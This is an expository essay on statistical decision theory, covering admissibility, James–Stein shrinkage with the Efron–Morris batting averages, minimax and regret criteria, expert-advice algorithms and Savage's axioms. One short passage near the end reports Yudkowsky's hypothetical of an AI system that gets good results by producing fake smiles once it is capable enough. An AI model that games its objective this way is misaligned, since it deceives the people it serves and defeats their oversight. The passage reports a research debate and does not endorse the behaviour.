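Ordinary probability theory is *countably additive*, meaning that if infinitely many events can be listed one after another and no two can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective probability, and Savage recommended requiring this only for finitely many events. A *finitely additive* prior can then be uniform over the whole line. It gives θ probability zero of lying in any particular interval between neighbouring whole numbers, such as 0 to 1, but probability one of lying in some such interval.

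The theorem for such priors concerns *extended admissibility*, a weaker property than admissibility. A rule is extended admissible if no other rule has a lower risk by at least some fixed positive amount for every θ. For example, a rule is extended admissible but not admissible if the only rules with lower risk at every θ improve on it by margins that shrink towards zero as θ goes to infinity. In *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility* (1976, published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 1978), Heath and Sudderth prove that if the loss has an upper limit, a rule is extended admissible exactly when it is Bayes for some finitely additive prior. As in the finite case, the proof separates two convex sets, one containing the risk differences between other rules and the given rule, and the other containing the functions that stay below zero by a fixed margin.

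Heath and Sudderth prove a similar result about betting. A bookie sees the data and posts odds on θ, and a gambler may then place finitely many bets. The odds are coherent if the gambler cannot secure expected winnings above some fixed positive amount for every θ. They show that odds are coherent exactly when they come from a finitely additive prior. For a normal mean, a uniform finitely additive prior gives the same posterior as the improper uniform prior, so the usual posterior is coherent. Some other improper priors produce odds that the gambler can exploit.

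Finitely additive priors have problems of their own. Some have no posterior, and *Coherent Inference from Improper Priors and from Finitely Additive Priors* (Heath and Sudderth, 1989) gives an example with an ordinary model for the data. Averages can also depend on whether one averages over the data or the parameter first. The equivalence between minimizing Bayes risk and minimizing expected loss after seeing the data relies on swapping that order, so it can fail.

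The limit on the loss is another restriction, since squared error on the whole line has no upper limit. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues remove it in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (2019), where they assume only that losses cannot be arbitrarily negative and prove that every admissible rule is Bayes. Their result also requires allowing rules to randomize in a finitely additive way, so that someone can choose a forecast below ½ but closer to ½ than any positive distance one names. The probabilities of events no longer determine the average of an unbounded loss, so a prior has to specify more than those probabilities.

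### Priors with infinitesimal and infinite numbers

Duanmu and Roy keep the ordinary rules of probability but use a larger set of numbers. *Nonstandard analysis*, a branch of mathematical logic, extends the real numbers with positive "infinitesimals", which are smaller than every ordinary positive number, and infinite numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number. The larger system obeys the same basic laws of arithmetic. A nonstandard prior is a probability distribution that can use these numbers, such as a normal distribution with an infinite standard deviation K.

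Under that prior, the Bayes risk of the guess X exceeds the smallest possible Bayes risk by 1/(K² + 1), which is infinitesimal. Their theorem generalizes this case. Among rules with finite risk, a rule is extended admissible if and only if, for some nonstandard prior, its Bayes risk is within an infinitesimal of the smallest achievable. The theorem needs no conditions on the model, the loss or the parameter. It also covers the coin with a positive chance of heads, because "always guess 0" is almost optimal for someone certain that the chance is a particular infinitesimal.

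In a nonstandard system, an infinite set can contain every ordinary parameter value and still have the formal properties of finite sets. The finite proof therefore works for such a set, including the division that failed for X.

This is the most general match between the two schools' standards, but it gives a Bayesian less than Wald's finite theorem does. The rule only has to come infinitesimally close to minimizing Bayes risk, and the proof shows that a suitable prior exists but doesn't, in general, give a way to write it down. It is hard to see how such a prior could describe anyone's opinion about a length or an income. Duanmu and Roy call extended admissibility much weaker than admissibility, and leave open how to characterize admissible rules in the same way. The difference between the two properties already matters when someone estimates three means instead of one.

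### Three or more means

Let X₁ to X_k be independent normal observations with variance 1 and unknown means θ₁ to θ_k, and let the loss be the sum of the k squared errors. Estimating each mean by its own observation has risk k whatever the means are. This rule is minimax (no rule has a smaller maximum risk) and generalized Bayes under a flat prior. It is admissible for k = 1 and k = 2, but in 1956 Charles Stein proved that another rule dominates it whenever k is 3 or more.

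Blyth's argument gives a hint of why the number of means matters. With a normal prior of variance τ² for each mean, the most that any rule can gain on the observations is k/(τ² + 1). The prior probability of a fixed region falls in proportion to 1/τᵏ. For three or more means, it falls faster than the ceiling, so a local improvement no longer leads to a contradiction. (For two means, they fall at the same rate, and the proof needs more carefully chosen priors.)

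Willard James and Stein gave an explicit rule in 1961. Let S be the sum of the squared observations. The James–Stein rule guesses

(1 − (k − 2)/S) × Xᵢ

for each mean, which pulls all the observations towards zero by the same proportion. Any other point chosen in advance can replace zero. The rule makes sense because the average value of S is k plus the sum of the squared means, so the observations tend to lie further from zero, taken together, than the means do.

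A later proof rests on an identity, also due to Stein. For any reasonably smooth function g of the observations,

E[(Xᵢ − θᵢ) g(X)] = E[∂g/∂Xᵢ].

It follows from integration by parts, because the slope of the normal density at x is −(x − θ) times the density. Now write a rule as X + g(X), where g is a vector of corrections g₁ to g_k. Expanding the square and applying the identity gives its total risk as

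k + E[Σ gᵢ² + 2 Σ ∂gᵢ/∂Xᵢ].

The unknown means have disappeared from inside the brackets. For the James–Stein rule, gᵢ = −(k − 2)Xᵢ/S. The sum of the squared corrections is (k − 2)²/S. The derivative of Xᵢ/S is 1/S − 2Xᵢ²/S², and these add up to (k − 2)/S, so the second term is −2(k − 2)²/S. The risk is therefore

k − (k − 2)² E[1/S],

which is below k whatever the means are. With two means, the correction is zero and the rule is just X.

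If ten means are all equal to zero, the average of 1/S is 1/8, so the risk is 10 − 64/8 = 2, compared with 10 for the observations themselves. The gain shrinks as the means move away from zero but never disappears:

| Distance of each of the ten means from zero | Risk of the observations | Risk of James–Stein |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.21 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.62 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.94 |

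The proof doesn't require the means to be related. In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson discuss a well-known example that combines the batting averages of 18 baseball players with the share of foreign cars in Chicago. Pulling all 19 figures towards their common average still lowers the expected total error.

Stein's estimates also depend on how one records the data. Suppose 40% of a sample of cars is foreign and 60% domestic, and one estimates a share of cars together with the players' batting averages, which are around 26%. The method pulls the share toward those averages, so it lowers the foreign share from 40% if one estimates that, or the domestic share from 60% if one estimates that instead. Either way, the expected total error is lower than for the raw figures, but the two estimated shares no longer add up to 100%. A rule that gave the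 same answer under either description and shifted along with the data would avoid this problem, but Brown showed in 1966 that, for a wide range of losses and distributions, the best rule that shifts along with the data is inadmissible in three or more dimensions. So the paradox does not depend on squared error or the normal distribution, and lowering the total error means giving up a kind of consistency most people would take for granted.

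### Eighteen batting averages

The mathematician John Tukey said in 1972 that such rules would reduce error by at most ten percent in practice. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) tested the method by using 18 major league baseball players' batting averages over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it.

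The players were all those whom the *New York Times* reported with exactly 45 at-bats on either of two dates in April and May. Equal numbers of at-bats gave the observations equal variances, which the simple form of the rule requires. Efron and Morris chose this stage of the season partly to include Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter who was batting .400, because an extreme case should be unfavourable to the method. They transformed the averages to give each a variance close to 1, and pulled them towards the average of the 18 players. Estimating that average from the data changes the constant k − 2 to k − 3. With these data, the rule removed 79% of each player's distance from the average.

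On the transformed scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own early averages and 5.01 for the Stein estimates, a reduction of 71%. The Stein estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. It was very slightly worse for Clemente, lowering his .400 to .290 when he batted .346 for the rest of the season. Both methods had their largest error on Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then batted .316.

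This is one sample from one season, and baseball suits the method because professional players differ little in ability compared with the luck in 45 at-bats. Stein's theorem guarantees some gain even without such similarity, but the gain is larger when the players are similar. Still, the result shows that Tukey's ten percent was too low for at least some realistic problems. Efron and Morris also report that they tried no other examples for their article.

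The theorem guarantees a lower total risk, but not a lower risk for each player. The risk for a single mean can be as high as about k/4 times the risk of its own observation, and for 18 players the maximum is 4.6 times. Efron and Morris therefore propose limiting how far an estimate can move from its observation. A limit of 0.68 standard deviations lowers the maximum risk for one player from 4.6 to 1.52 and keeps 80% of the reduction in total risk. With this limit, Clemente's estimate was .351, much closer than the unmodified estimate to the .346 he achieved, but the total error for all the players was higher.

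### How each school reads the result

To a Bayesian, shrinkage is unsurprising. Suppose the means themselves come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The posterior mean of each is then

(1 − 1/(1 + τ²)) × Xᵢ,

so every Bayesian with such a prior shrinks the observations. On this reading, Stein's result is a warning against flat priors. A flat prior on one mean does little harm, but flat priors on many means add up to near-certainty that the whole vector is very far from any given point.

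Vassend and colleagues object that this does not explain why anyone should shrink unrelated quantities together. If a Bayesian believes that a player's ability and Chicago's cars are independent, the expected total loss under the posterior splits into a separate term for each, and the best estimate of one ignores the data about the other. A prior that ties them together would express a belief that their values are close, which this person does not hold. They conclude that a Bayesian who accepts Stein's result in such cases must treat priors as tools rather than beliefs.

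That conclusion goes further than the theorem requires. A Bayesian with separate normal priors for the 19 quantities, each with finite variance, does not use the raw observations as estimates. The resulting rule is admissible because it is Bayes for a prior that covers every possible value, so no James–Stein rule dominates it. Stein's theorem is a problem for a Bayesian with a flat prior, but not for one with priors like these.

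A frequentist can use the James–Stein rule without any opinion about the means, because its total risk is lower than that of the raw observations whatever the means are. A badly chosen target only makes the gain small. A fixed Bayesian rule has no such guarantee. With a prior variance of 1, the Bayesian estimates each mean as Xᵢ/2. For ten means equal to zero, this rule has a total risk of 2.5. If each mean is 10 units from zero, its total risk is 252.5, while that of the James–Stein rule is 9.94.

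A frequentist who shrinks the estimates has to decide that total error is what matters. Vassend and colleagues imagine two people with the same data on three problems. One wants a small total error and should shrink the estimates. The other wants a small error on each problem for its own sake and should not shrink them, and the data do not determine which of them is right.

*Empirical Bayes* methods combine the two readings by estimating the prior from the data. If the means come from the normal distribution above, the observations have variance 1 + τ², and (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + τ²). Substituting this estimate into the Bayes rule gives exactly the James–Stein rule. Efron and Morris show that, whatever the value of τ, the James–Stein rule achieves a fraction (k − 2)/k of the reduction in average risk that a Bayesian who knew τ would achieve over the raw observations,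 which is 80% for ten means and 89% for 18. The guarantee on total risk holds even if the assumption about the prior is false.

Empirical Bayes is not fully Bayesian, because it uses the data to choose the prior. The James–Stein rule is also inadmissible. When S is below k − 2, the factor in front of Xᵢ is negative and the guess has the opposite sign from Xᵢ, so replacing a negative factor with zero gives a better rule. Even this version is inadmissible, because its slope changes abruptly where the factor reaches zero, while an admissible rule in this model must be generalized Bayes and so vary smoothly with the data. Vassend and colleagues still consider the James–Stein rule reasonable to use, because it is simple and its risk is close to that of the rules that dominate it.

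For five or more means, William Strawderman found proper priors in 1971 whose Bayes rules are admissible and have a lower total risk than the observations, whatever the true means are. So a rule based on a proper prior can also have a frequentist guarantee of improving on the observations, though the prior may or may not express anyone's beliefs.

### Is admissibility the right standard?

The econometrician Aris Spanos argues in *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference* that Stein's result should not worry a frequentist. He follows R. A. Fisher, who rejected Wald's framework for scientific inference. Spanos holds that the purpose of estimation is to learn the one true value of θ that produced the data. Admissibility compares rules over all possible values, which he considers irrelevant to that purpose. A "crystal ball" that ignores the data and always answers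 7,405,926 is admissible, while a sensible rule such as the sample median can be inadmissible.

Spanos's preferred minimum requirement is *consistency*, meaning that the estimate should converge to the true value as the data accumulate. The crystal ball fails this requirement. With one observation for each mean, neither the James–Stein rule nor the raw observations are consistent, so he finds comparing them pointless. With many observations for each mean, the James–Stein rule reduces the total error by accepting more bias in the individual estimates, which he regards as abandoning the true values for the sake of an arbitrary loss function.

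The crystal ball is admissible and useless, like the rule that never withholds a batch of lamps. But Stein's result concerns a dominated rule, and in that case comparing risks at every θ serves Spanos's own purpose. A rule with lower risk at every θ also has lower risk at the true θ, even though nobody knows which value that is.

Consistency cannot serve this purpose, because it concerns only what happens as the data grow without limit. A rule that gives 7,405,926 as its estimate for the first million observations and the sample mean after that is consistent but useless to anyone with a thousand observations. Consistency also does not favour the raw averages over the James–Stein rule. When the number of means is fixed and the observations of each increase, the averages become more precise, the shrinkage fades, and both rules converge to the true values.

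Spanos's argument about the loss function is stronger, because nothing in the data requires adding up the errors of separate problems. Brown's results show that the paradox holds under many ways of measuring the errors, but it depends on combining them. Someone who wants to estimate only Roberto Clemente's true ability, using only his 45 at-bats and a normal approximation, cannot find a rule that dominates Clemente's own average.

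## Minimax rules and regret guarantees

Admissibility leaves the lamp manufacturer with 27 cutoffs, plus the mixtures of neighbouring ones, and gives no reason to prefer any of them. The main frequentist answer is the *minimax* criterion, which selects the rule whose risk function has the lowest maximum. Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* quotes Wald's justification that a minimax solution seems reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it.

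### A game against Nature

Suppose again that the lamp manufacturer's loss is 1 for either error. With cutoff 2, the manufacturer withholds a good batch with probability 0.264 and sells a bad one with probability 0.271, so the highest risk is 0.271. The manufacturer can lower this risk slightly by also withholding, at random, 1.2% of the batches with exactly one defective lamp in the sample. Both error probabilities are then 0.2688.

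No rule has a lower maximum risk, and the proof uses a prior. It treats the problem as a game in which the manufacturer chooses a rule and an opponent, whom statisticians call Nature, chooses the probability that the batch is good so as to make the expected loss as large as possible. If Nature chooses 34.7%, a manufacturer who finds one defective lamp expects the same loss from selling as from withholding. Cutoff 1, cutoff 2 and all mixtures of the two then have a Bayes risk of 0.2688, and no rule has a lower one. Because a rule's Bayes risk is an average of its risks, its maximum risk is at least as large, so every rule has a maximum risk of at least 0.2688. Nature's best choice is called the *least favorable prior*, the prior for which the lowest achievable Bayes risk is largest.

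The argument works for any prior, as Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, shows. For every rule δ and prior π,

highest risk of δ ≥ average risk of δ under π ≥ Bayes risk of the Bayes rule for π.

For any prior, the lowest achievable average risk is a lower bound on every rule's maximum risk. If the Bayes rule for some prior has the same risk at every θ, its maximum risk equals its average risk, so it attains the bound. That rule is therefore minimax, and its prior is least favorable.

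Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, state the connection in terms of a game between the statistician and Nature. If the players reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only their own choice, the statistician's rule is both minimax and Bayes for Nature's prior. Some games have no equilibrium. For a single normal mean, for example, no prior is least favorable. But the increasingly wide normal priors from Blyth's proof give lower bounds on the worst-case risk of any rule, and these bounds approach 1, the constant risk of X, so X is minimax.

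### Sixteen tosses again

For the coin, Hoff looks for a constant-risk rule among those that add the same number a of imaginary heads and imaginary tails. With 16 tosses, such a rule guesses (X + a)/(16 + 2a), and its risk is

[a² + (16 − 4a²) θ(1 − θ)] / (16 + 2a)².

Setting a = 0 gives X/16, and a = 1 gives Laplace's rule. The term with θ disappears when a = 2, so the minimax rule is (X + 2)/20, with a risk of 4/400 = 0.01 whatever the chance of heads. The other two rules both have a higher maximum risk.

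The minimax rule has a higher risk than X/16 for lopsided coins. The risk of X/16 is below the minimax rule's 0.01 whenever θ is below 0.2 or above 0.8, and at θ = 0.05 it is 0.003, less than a third of the minimax rule's.

The guarantee extends beyond coins to observations with any distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Hoff proves that the same formula, with X now the sum of the observations, is still minimax for estimating the mean of that distribution. A coin toss has the largest variance of any distribution on the interval with the same mean, so it is the hardest case. A Bayesian who wanted to be equally general would need a prior over all distributions on the interval.

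### What the least favorable prior means

The minimax rule for 16 tosses is the Bayes rule for the prior with density 6θ(1 − θ), which is the opinion of someone who began with a uniform prior and then saw one head and one tail. This prior gives a probability of about 30% to θ lying between 0.4 and 0.6. For 1,600 tosses, the minimax rule adds 20 imaginary heads and 20 imaginary tails, and the corresponding prior gives about 80% to the same range. So the implied opinion changes with the sample size, as it did for the lamp manufacturer. The rule also doesn't determine a unique prior. Hoff points out that with n tosses the estimates depend only on the first n + 1 moments of the prior (the averages of θ, θ², and so on), so many different priors lead to the same rule.

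People who find that prior absurd can still use it in a proof, as Wald did, and the bound of 0.01 holds for them too. But for the machine that makes defective parts less than 10% of the time, the minimax rule protects against values of θ that experience has ruled out. A frequentist can restrict θ to the range from 0 to 0.1 and find the minimax rule there, but this also uses information from outside the data.

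The dependence on sample size also makes the minimax estimator a poor choice when there is a lot of data. With 1,600 tosses, its risk is lower than that of the observed share only for θ between 0.39 and 0.61, and by at most 5%. At θ = 0.1, its risk is 2.6 times that of the observed share.

The choice of loss matters as much. If the loss is (θ − a)²/[θ(1 − θ)], where a is the guess, errors count for more when θ is close to 0 or 1. The rule X/16 then has a risk of 1/16 for every θ strictly between 0 and 1, and it is both minimax and Bayes for Laplace's uniform prior. Under squared error, the same prior leads to (X + 1)/18. Bayesians also need a loss function, but their prior does not change with the loss, while the least favorable prior does.

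Minimax estimates of related quantities can also be inconsistent. Suppose two coins are tossed 16 times each, giving X heads for one and Y for the other, and we want to estimate the difference between their chances of heads. Subtracting the two minimax estimates gives (Y − X)/20, but Hoff shows that the minimax estimate of the difference is about (Y − X)/18.8. The least favorable prior for the difference puts all its probability on the two chances adding up to 1, so that if one coin lands heads 70% of the time the other does so 30% of the time, which nobody would believe of two unrelated coins.

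### When the worst case decides everything

Savage objected in 1951 that minimax is "ultra-pessimistic" and can require people to act as though they were ignorant, however much evidence they have. In an example from Manski, an old treatment is known to succeed in, say, 50% of patients, and a trial tests a new one. A planner wants the highest success rate and judges each rule by the lowest expected success rate it could produce. Any rule that adopts the new treatment after some trial results may adopt it when it is worse than the old one, which would bring the expected success rate below 50%. Never adopting it guarantees exactly 50%. The minimax planner therefore keeps the old treatment, even if 1,000 out of 1,000 trial patients recover on the new one. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that a government relying on foreign trials would also keep the status quo under this criterion, regardless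 of the data.

In other problems the worst case does not distinguish between rules. If one possibility is a form of the disease that kills every patient under any treatment, all rules have the same worst outcome. Something similar happens when estimating a normal mean if the variance is unknown and has no upper limit. Every estimator's risk can then be arbitrarily large, so all of them are minimax, including a fixed guess. One remedy is to set an upper limit on the variance. The sample mean is then minimax whatever the limit is, but Hoff finds this remedy not entirely satisfying. He prefers to divide the squared error by the variance, which gives the sample mean a constant risk.

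A minimax rule can be dominated. For example, with three or more normal means, the James–Stein rule dominates the raw observations but has the same maximum risk, so both are minimax. A minimax rule is sure to be admissible only if it is unique.

### Minimax regret

Savage proposed measuring *regret* instead, the difference between an action's loss and the loss of the best action for the true state of the world. The minimax-regret rule minimizes the maximum expected regret. A world where every patient dies whatever the treatment no longer affects the choice, because every treatment has zero regret there.

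In the trial, regret is the difference between the two success rates multiplied by the probability of choosing the worse treatment. Never adopting the new treatment has a maximum regret of 0.5, which occurs if the new treatment always works. Suppose the trial has 16 patients and the planner adopts the new treatment if more than half of them recover, tossing a coin if exactly half do. The maximum regret is then about 0.021, which occurs when the new treatment's true success rate is around 59.5% or 40.5%. If the two rates are further apart, a mistake lowers the success rate more but is much less likely.

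The two criteria also differ when there are only bounds and no sample data, a case for which *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives formulas. Suppose the success rate of treatment A lies between 50% and 60%, and that of B between 40% and 90%. A is better if judged by the lowest possible success rate. But choosing A can lose up to 40 points relative to B, while choosing B can lose at most 20 relative to A, so minimax regret selects B. If the planner can divide the population, minimax regret gives B to two thirds of it and A to one third, which reduces the largest possible loss to about 13 points. Regret does not help with the normal mean of unknown variance, because a correct guess there has no loss and regret therefore equals loss.

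Economists have revived minimax regret as a criterion for choosing treatments from trials. With two treatments, the minimax-regret rule is usually close to picking whichever did better in the trial. Joo (2025), in *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs*, studies several treatments with normally distributed estimates. Joo solves the game against Nature and finds that the least favorable prior has exactly one possible state for each treatment, in which that treatment is best. Picking the treatment with the best estimate is minimax-regret optimal for two treatments, even if one estimate is noisier, but not for three or more with unequal noise, where a treatment with a noisier estimate needs stronger evidence to be chosen.

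The criterion also changes how large a trial should be. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, discusses a trial that compared lymph node surgery with observation in 1,939 melanoma patients. Its designers accepted a 17% chance of missing a difference of 5 percentage points in survival, which implies an acceptable regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep regret below that level, assuming that lymphedema, a side effect, lowers a patient's welfare by a fifth. The conventional design also limits the chance of adopting a useless treatment to 5%, while regret treats both kinds of mistake alike, so a regulator who thinks new treatments should bear the burden of proof will not accept the smaller trial.

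In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) add a third option, which is to postpone the decision and collect more data. The minimax-regret rule recommends a follow-up study if it costs less than a threshold they call the *A-value*. They computed the A-value for 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programs, assuming a $10 million rollout and a follow-up as precise as the original study. The median was about $3,500 and the mean $310,000. If a follow-up costs $500,000, the rule recommends one for only three of the programs. The calculation requires an estimate and its standard error but no prior.

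### Objections to regret

Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that, under minimax regret, an option nobody chooses can change the choice between two others. Suppose treatment A cures 50% of patients in either of two possible worlds, and B cures 80% in the first and 30% in the second. The maximum regret is 30 points for A and 20 for B, so minimax regret selects B. Now add treatment C, which cures nobody in the first world and 90% in the second. The maximum regret becomes 40 points for A, 60 for B and 80 for C, so the rule now selects A, although the cure rates of A and B have not changed. A defender can explain the change by saying that C reveals how much there is to lose in the second world, but the decision still depends on which alternatives someone has thought to list.

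Some studies argue that minimax regret has the same fault that Savage found in minimax. According to Sadler's *Minimax and the value of information* (2015), Giovanni Parmigiani showed in 1992 that a person who minimizes maximum regret would never pay for some relevant experiments. Sadler replies that one can always devise an experiment this person would pay for, which is not true of a person who uses minimax, and that Bayesians too would refuse to pay for some relevant experiments. Manski mentions a more serious case, from Jörg Stoye. If patients differ in a continuous characteristic such as weight, and the planner assumes nothing about how success rates at neighbouring weights are related, minimax regret leads to a rule that uses no data.

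Lim and Park ask whether someone who chose a minimax-regret rule would still want to follow it after seeing the data. They take an example from Stoye in which a fair coin assigns each of 1,100 patients to one of two treatments. The old treatment succeeds in 550 of 1,000 patients and the new one in 99 of 100. The minimax-regret rule counts each success of the new treatment and each failure of the old one as a vote for the new. This gives 99 + 450 = 549 votes out of 1,100, one short of half, so the rule chooses the old treatment even though it succeeded in 55% of its patients and the new one in 99%.

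The prior explains this. Lim and Park prove that every least favorable prior in this problem puts all its probability on the success rates differing by one particular amount, here about 2.3 percentage points. If both rates are close to 50%, each vote is about equally informative and counting votes makes sense. But the data show a difference of 44 points with a standard error below 2, which a Bayesian whose prior allowed for large differences would have detected.

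The example is extreme, since a fair coin would almost never assign 1,000 patients to one treatment and 100 to the other. With equal groups, the rule picks the better performer. But Lim and Park's simulations with 1,000 patients show that the rule and an ordinary significance test sometimes disagree in this way in realistic trials, mostly when success rates are close to 0 or 1. To fix this, they weight each possible dataset by how likely the planner thinks it is, and only then take the worst case over the parameter values still plausible given the data. This requires less than a full prior, but it still depends partly on the planner's judgment.

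### Guarantees without a probability model

Every rule so far assumes that the data come from a known family of distributions, but a branch of learning theory drops this assumption. Roth's *Learning in Games (and Games in Learning)* presents a problem from this branch, *prediction with expert advice*, as a game played over many rounds. In each round, a learner assigns probabilities to N advisers and follows one drawn at random with those probabilities. An opponent who knows the probabilities then gives each adviser a loss between 0 and 1. Regret here is the learner's total expected loss minus the total loss of the best adviser in hindsight.

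The problem is easy if one adviser never has a loss. The learner spreads probability evenly over the advisers with a perfect record. If the learner's expected loss in a round is 0.3, at least 30% of these advisers had a loss in that round, and the learner drops them. Since the perfect adviser always remains, the learner's total expected loss with N advisers is at most ln N. For a billion advisers, that is 20.7, however many rounds there are.

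If no adviser is perfect, the learner must not drop any of them completely. Following the adviser with the best record so far also fails. Roth describes two advisers whose losses alternate so that the current leader always has a loss in the next round. A learner who follows the leader then has a loss in almost every round, while each adviser has one in only half of them.

The *exponential-weights* algorithm avoids both mistakes. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the learner multiplies an adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number, and follows advisers in proportion to their weights. The proof compares two bounds on the total weight after T rounds:

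- The total is at least the weight of the best adviser, e^(−η × best total loss).
- A standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1 shows that each round multiplies the total by at most e^(−η × learner's loss + η²/8). The final total is therefore at most N e^(−η × learner's total loss + Tη²/8).

Combining the two and taking logarithms gives

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + Tη/8.

With η = √(8 ln N / T), the right side is √((T/2) ln N), the bound that *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates from a textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. Dividing by T, the average regret per round is at most √(ln N / 2T):

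| Advisers | After 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.102 | 0.032 |

In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, Steinhardt imagines someone who knows nothing about horses but sees a billion other people's bets before each race. If the results of any two bets on a race differ by at most a dollar, then after 10,000 races this person can finish at most 3.2 cents per race behind the best of the billion, on average over the person's own random choices. The races need not be independent, and the other bettors may copy each other. Steinhardt argues that this refutes the claim that frequentist methods need stronger assumptions than Bayesian ones. The guarantee does not require any of the bettors to have a true model of the races, whereas a Bayesian's claim that a rule minimizes expected loss relies on a prior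 and a model for the data.

### Bayesian updating as a special case

If the advisers state probabilities, we can use the logarithmic loss again. An adviser who gave the outcome probability p then has loss −ln p, and with η = 1 the algorithm multiplies that adviser's weight by e^(ln p) = p. After several rounds the weight is the product of these probabilities, which is the adviser's likelihood. Dividing by the total weight gives the posterior for a uniform prior over the advisers, so the algorithm updates the weights by Bayes' theorem.

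The learner forecasts with the weighted average of the advisers' probabilities. The probability this gives to the whole sequence is the average of the N likelihoods, which is at least 1/N times the largest of them. Taking minus the logarithm,

learner's total loss ≤ best adviser's total loss + ln N.

The regret is at most 20.7 for a billion advisers, even after a million rounds. So a Bayesian has a guarantee here that holds for every sequence, even if none of the advisers' probabilities are right. For other losses the method is no longer ordinary Bayesian updating, because η depends on the loss and often on the number of rounds. For squared error between forecasts and outcomes from 0 to 1, η can be ½, and the bound is 2 ln N. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) covers a wider family of losses with bounds of this type.

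The weights need not start out equal. If the starting weights add up to 1, ln(1/w) replaces ln N in the bound for an adviser with starting weight w. This allows infinitely many advisers, such as every computer program that makes forecasts. The starting weights act as a prior, but they measure how quickly the learner can catch up with each adviser rather than how likely that adviser is to be right.

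Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out a case where, even under logarithmic loss, Bayesian averaging does not achieve the minimax regret. In the coin example, suppose the advisers are all the constant forecasts from 0 to 1, and we forecast 16 tosses one at a time. Laplace's rule has its largest regret, ln 17 ≈ 2.83, when all tosses land the same way. The Jeffreys prior reduces the largest regret to 1.97, but the smallest that any method can achieve is about 1.74.

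### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound compares the learner with the advisers. If all billion bettors lose money, the learner may lose slightly more than the best of them. Steinhardt explicitly assumes that at least one model in the class predicts well, and thinks this clearer than assuming that the data came from the prior. But choosing good advisers then requires knowledge. Adding more advisers raises the bound only slightly, since it depends on the logarithm of N, but each one needs computing time.

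An algorithm that does nearly as well as the best adviser can still do worse than a simpler plan. Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues show in *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average* that any algorithm whose regret to the best adviser grows only as √T must, on some sequences, fall behind the average adviser by an amount that also grows as √T. Someone who divided their money equally among the advisers would never fall behind the average.

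Under a different criterion, a guarantee about past errors may be little help in predicting the next outcome. In 2005, Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced *defensive forecasting*, in which the forecaster chooses each probability to offset earlier errors. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, consider a sequence of zeros and ones and require only that the average forecast match the share of ones. The forecaster then predicts that each digit will equal the last one. After T rounds, the average forecast and the share of ones differ by at most 1/T, whatever the sequence. But if the digits alternate between 0 and 1, every forecast after the first is completely wrong.

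The remedy is to require more of the forecasts, for example that they also be right on average after a 0 and after a 1. Perdomo and Recht show how to meet many such requirements at once, with errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√T. The forecasts then pass the chosen tests as if each outcome had been a random draw with the stated probability, even if an opponent picked the outcomes. The forecaster chooses the tests, just as the forecaster chooses the advisers. Perdomo and Recht also stress that expecting the future to resemble the past is a separate assumption, which no theorem about the realized sequence supports.

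Yudkowsky's reply to Steinhardt focuses on this assumption. He imagines an AI system that got good results by making people happy, until it became capable enough to produce fake smiles instead. A good average over past rounds would not predict this change. Steinhardt sketches an answer in which the system can always consult its programmers for a small penalty, and does so while it is uncertain. He adds that without assumptions, any action might be disastrous, and that a Bayesian prior gives this possibility a low probability without ruling it out.

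## Savage's derivation of probability from preferences

Minimax and regret rules let a statistician choose without a prior, but Savage (1954) argues in *The Foundations of Statistics* that anyone with consistent preferences already has one, even if they have never thought about it. He starts from a person who ranks courses of action and sets out axioms for that ranking. The axioms contain no probabilities, yet they imply that the person acts as if averaging over a probability distribution.

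### States, consequences and acts

A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person, and an *act* is a function from states to consequences. Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten:

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
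| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

A statistical decision rule is also an act in Savage's sense. Each state specifies a value of the parameter and the data that will appear, and the consequence is the loss.

Savage assumes that a person can rank all acts, where an act is any function from states to consequences. Lecam (1977), in *A Note on Metastatistics*, points out that the two states and six consequences in Savage's omelet example make 36 acts, not just the three Savage lists. One of the 36 produces a six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. The theory therefore relies on preferences about acts that nobody could perform.

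### The axioms

Savage has seven axioms:

- **Ordering.** The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- **Sure thing.** If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are.
- **Stable tastes.** Learning that an event has occurred does not change which consequences the person prefers.
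- **Stable odds.** Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- **Some preference.** The person is not indifferent between all consequences.
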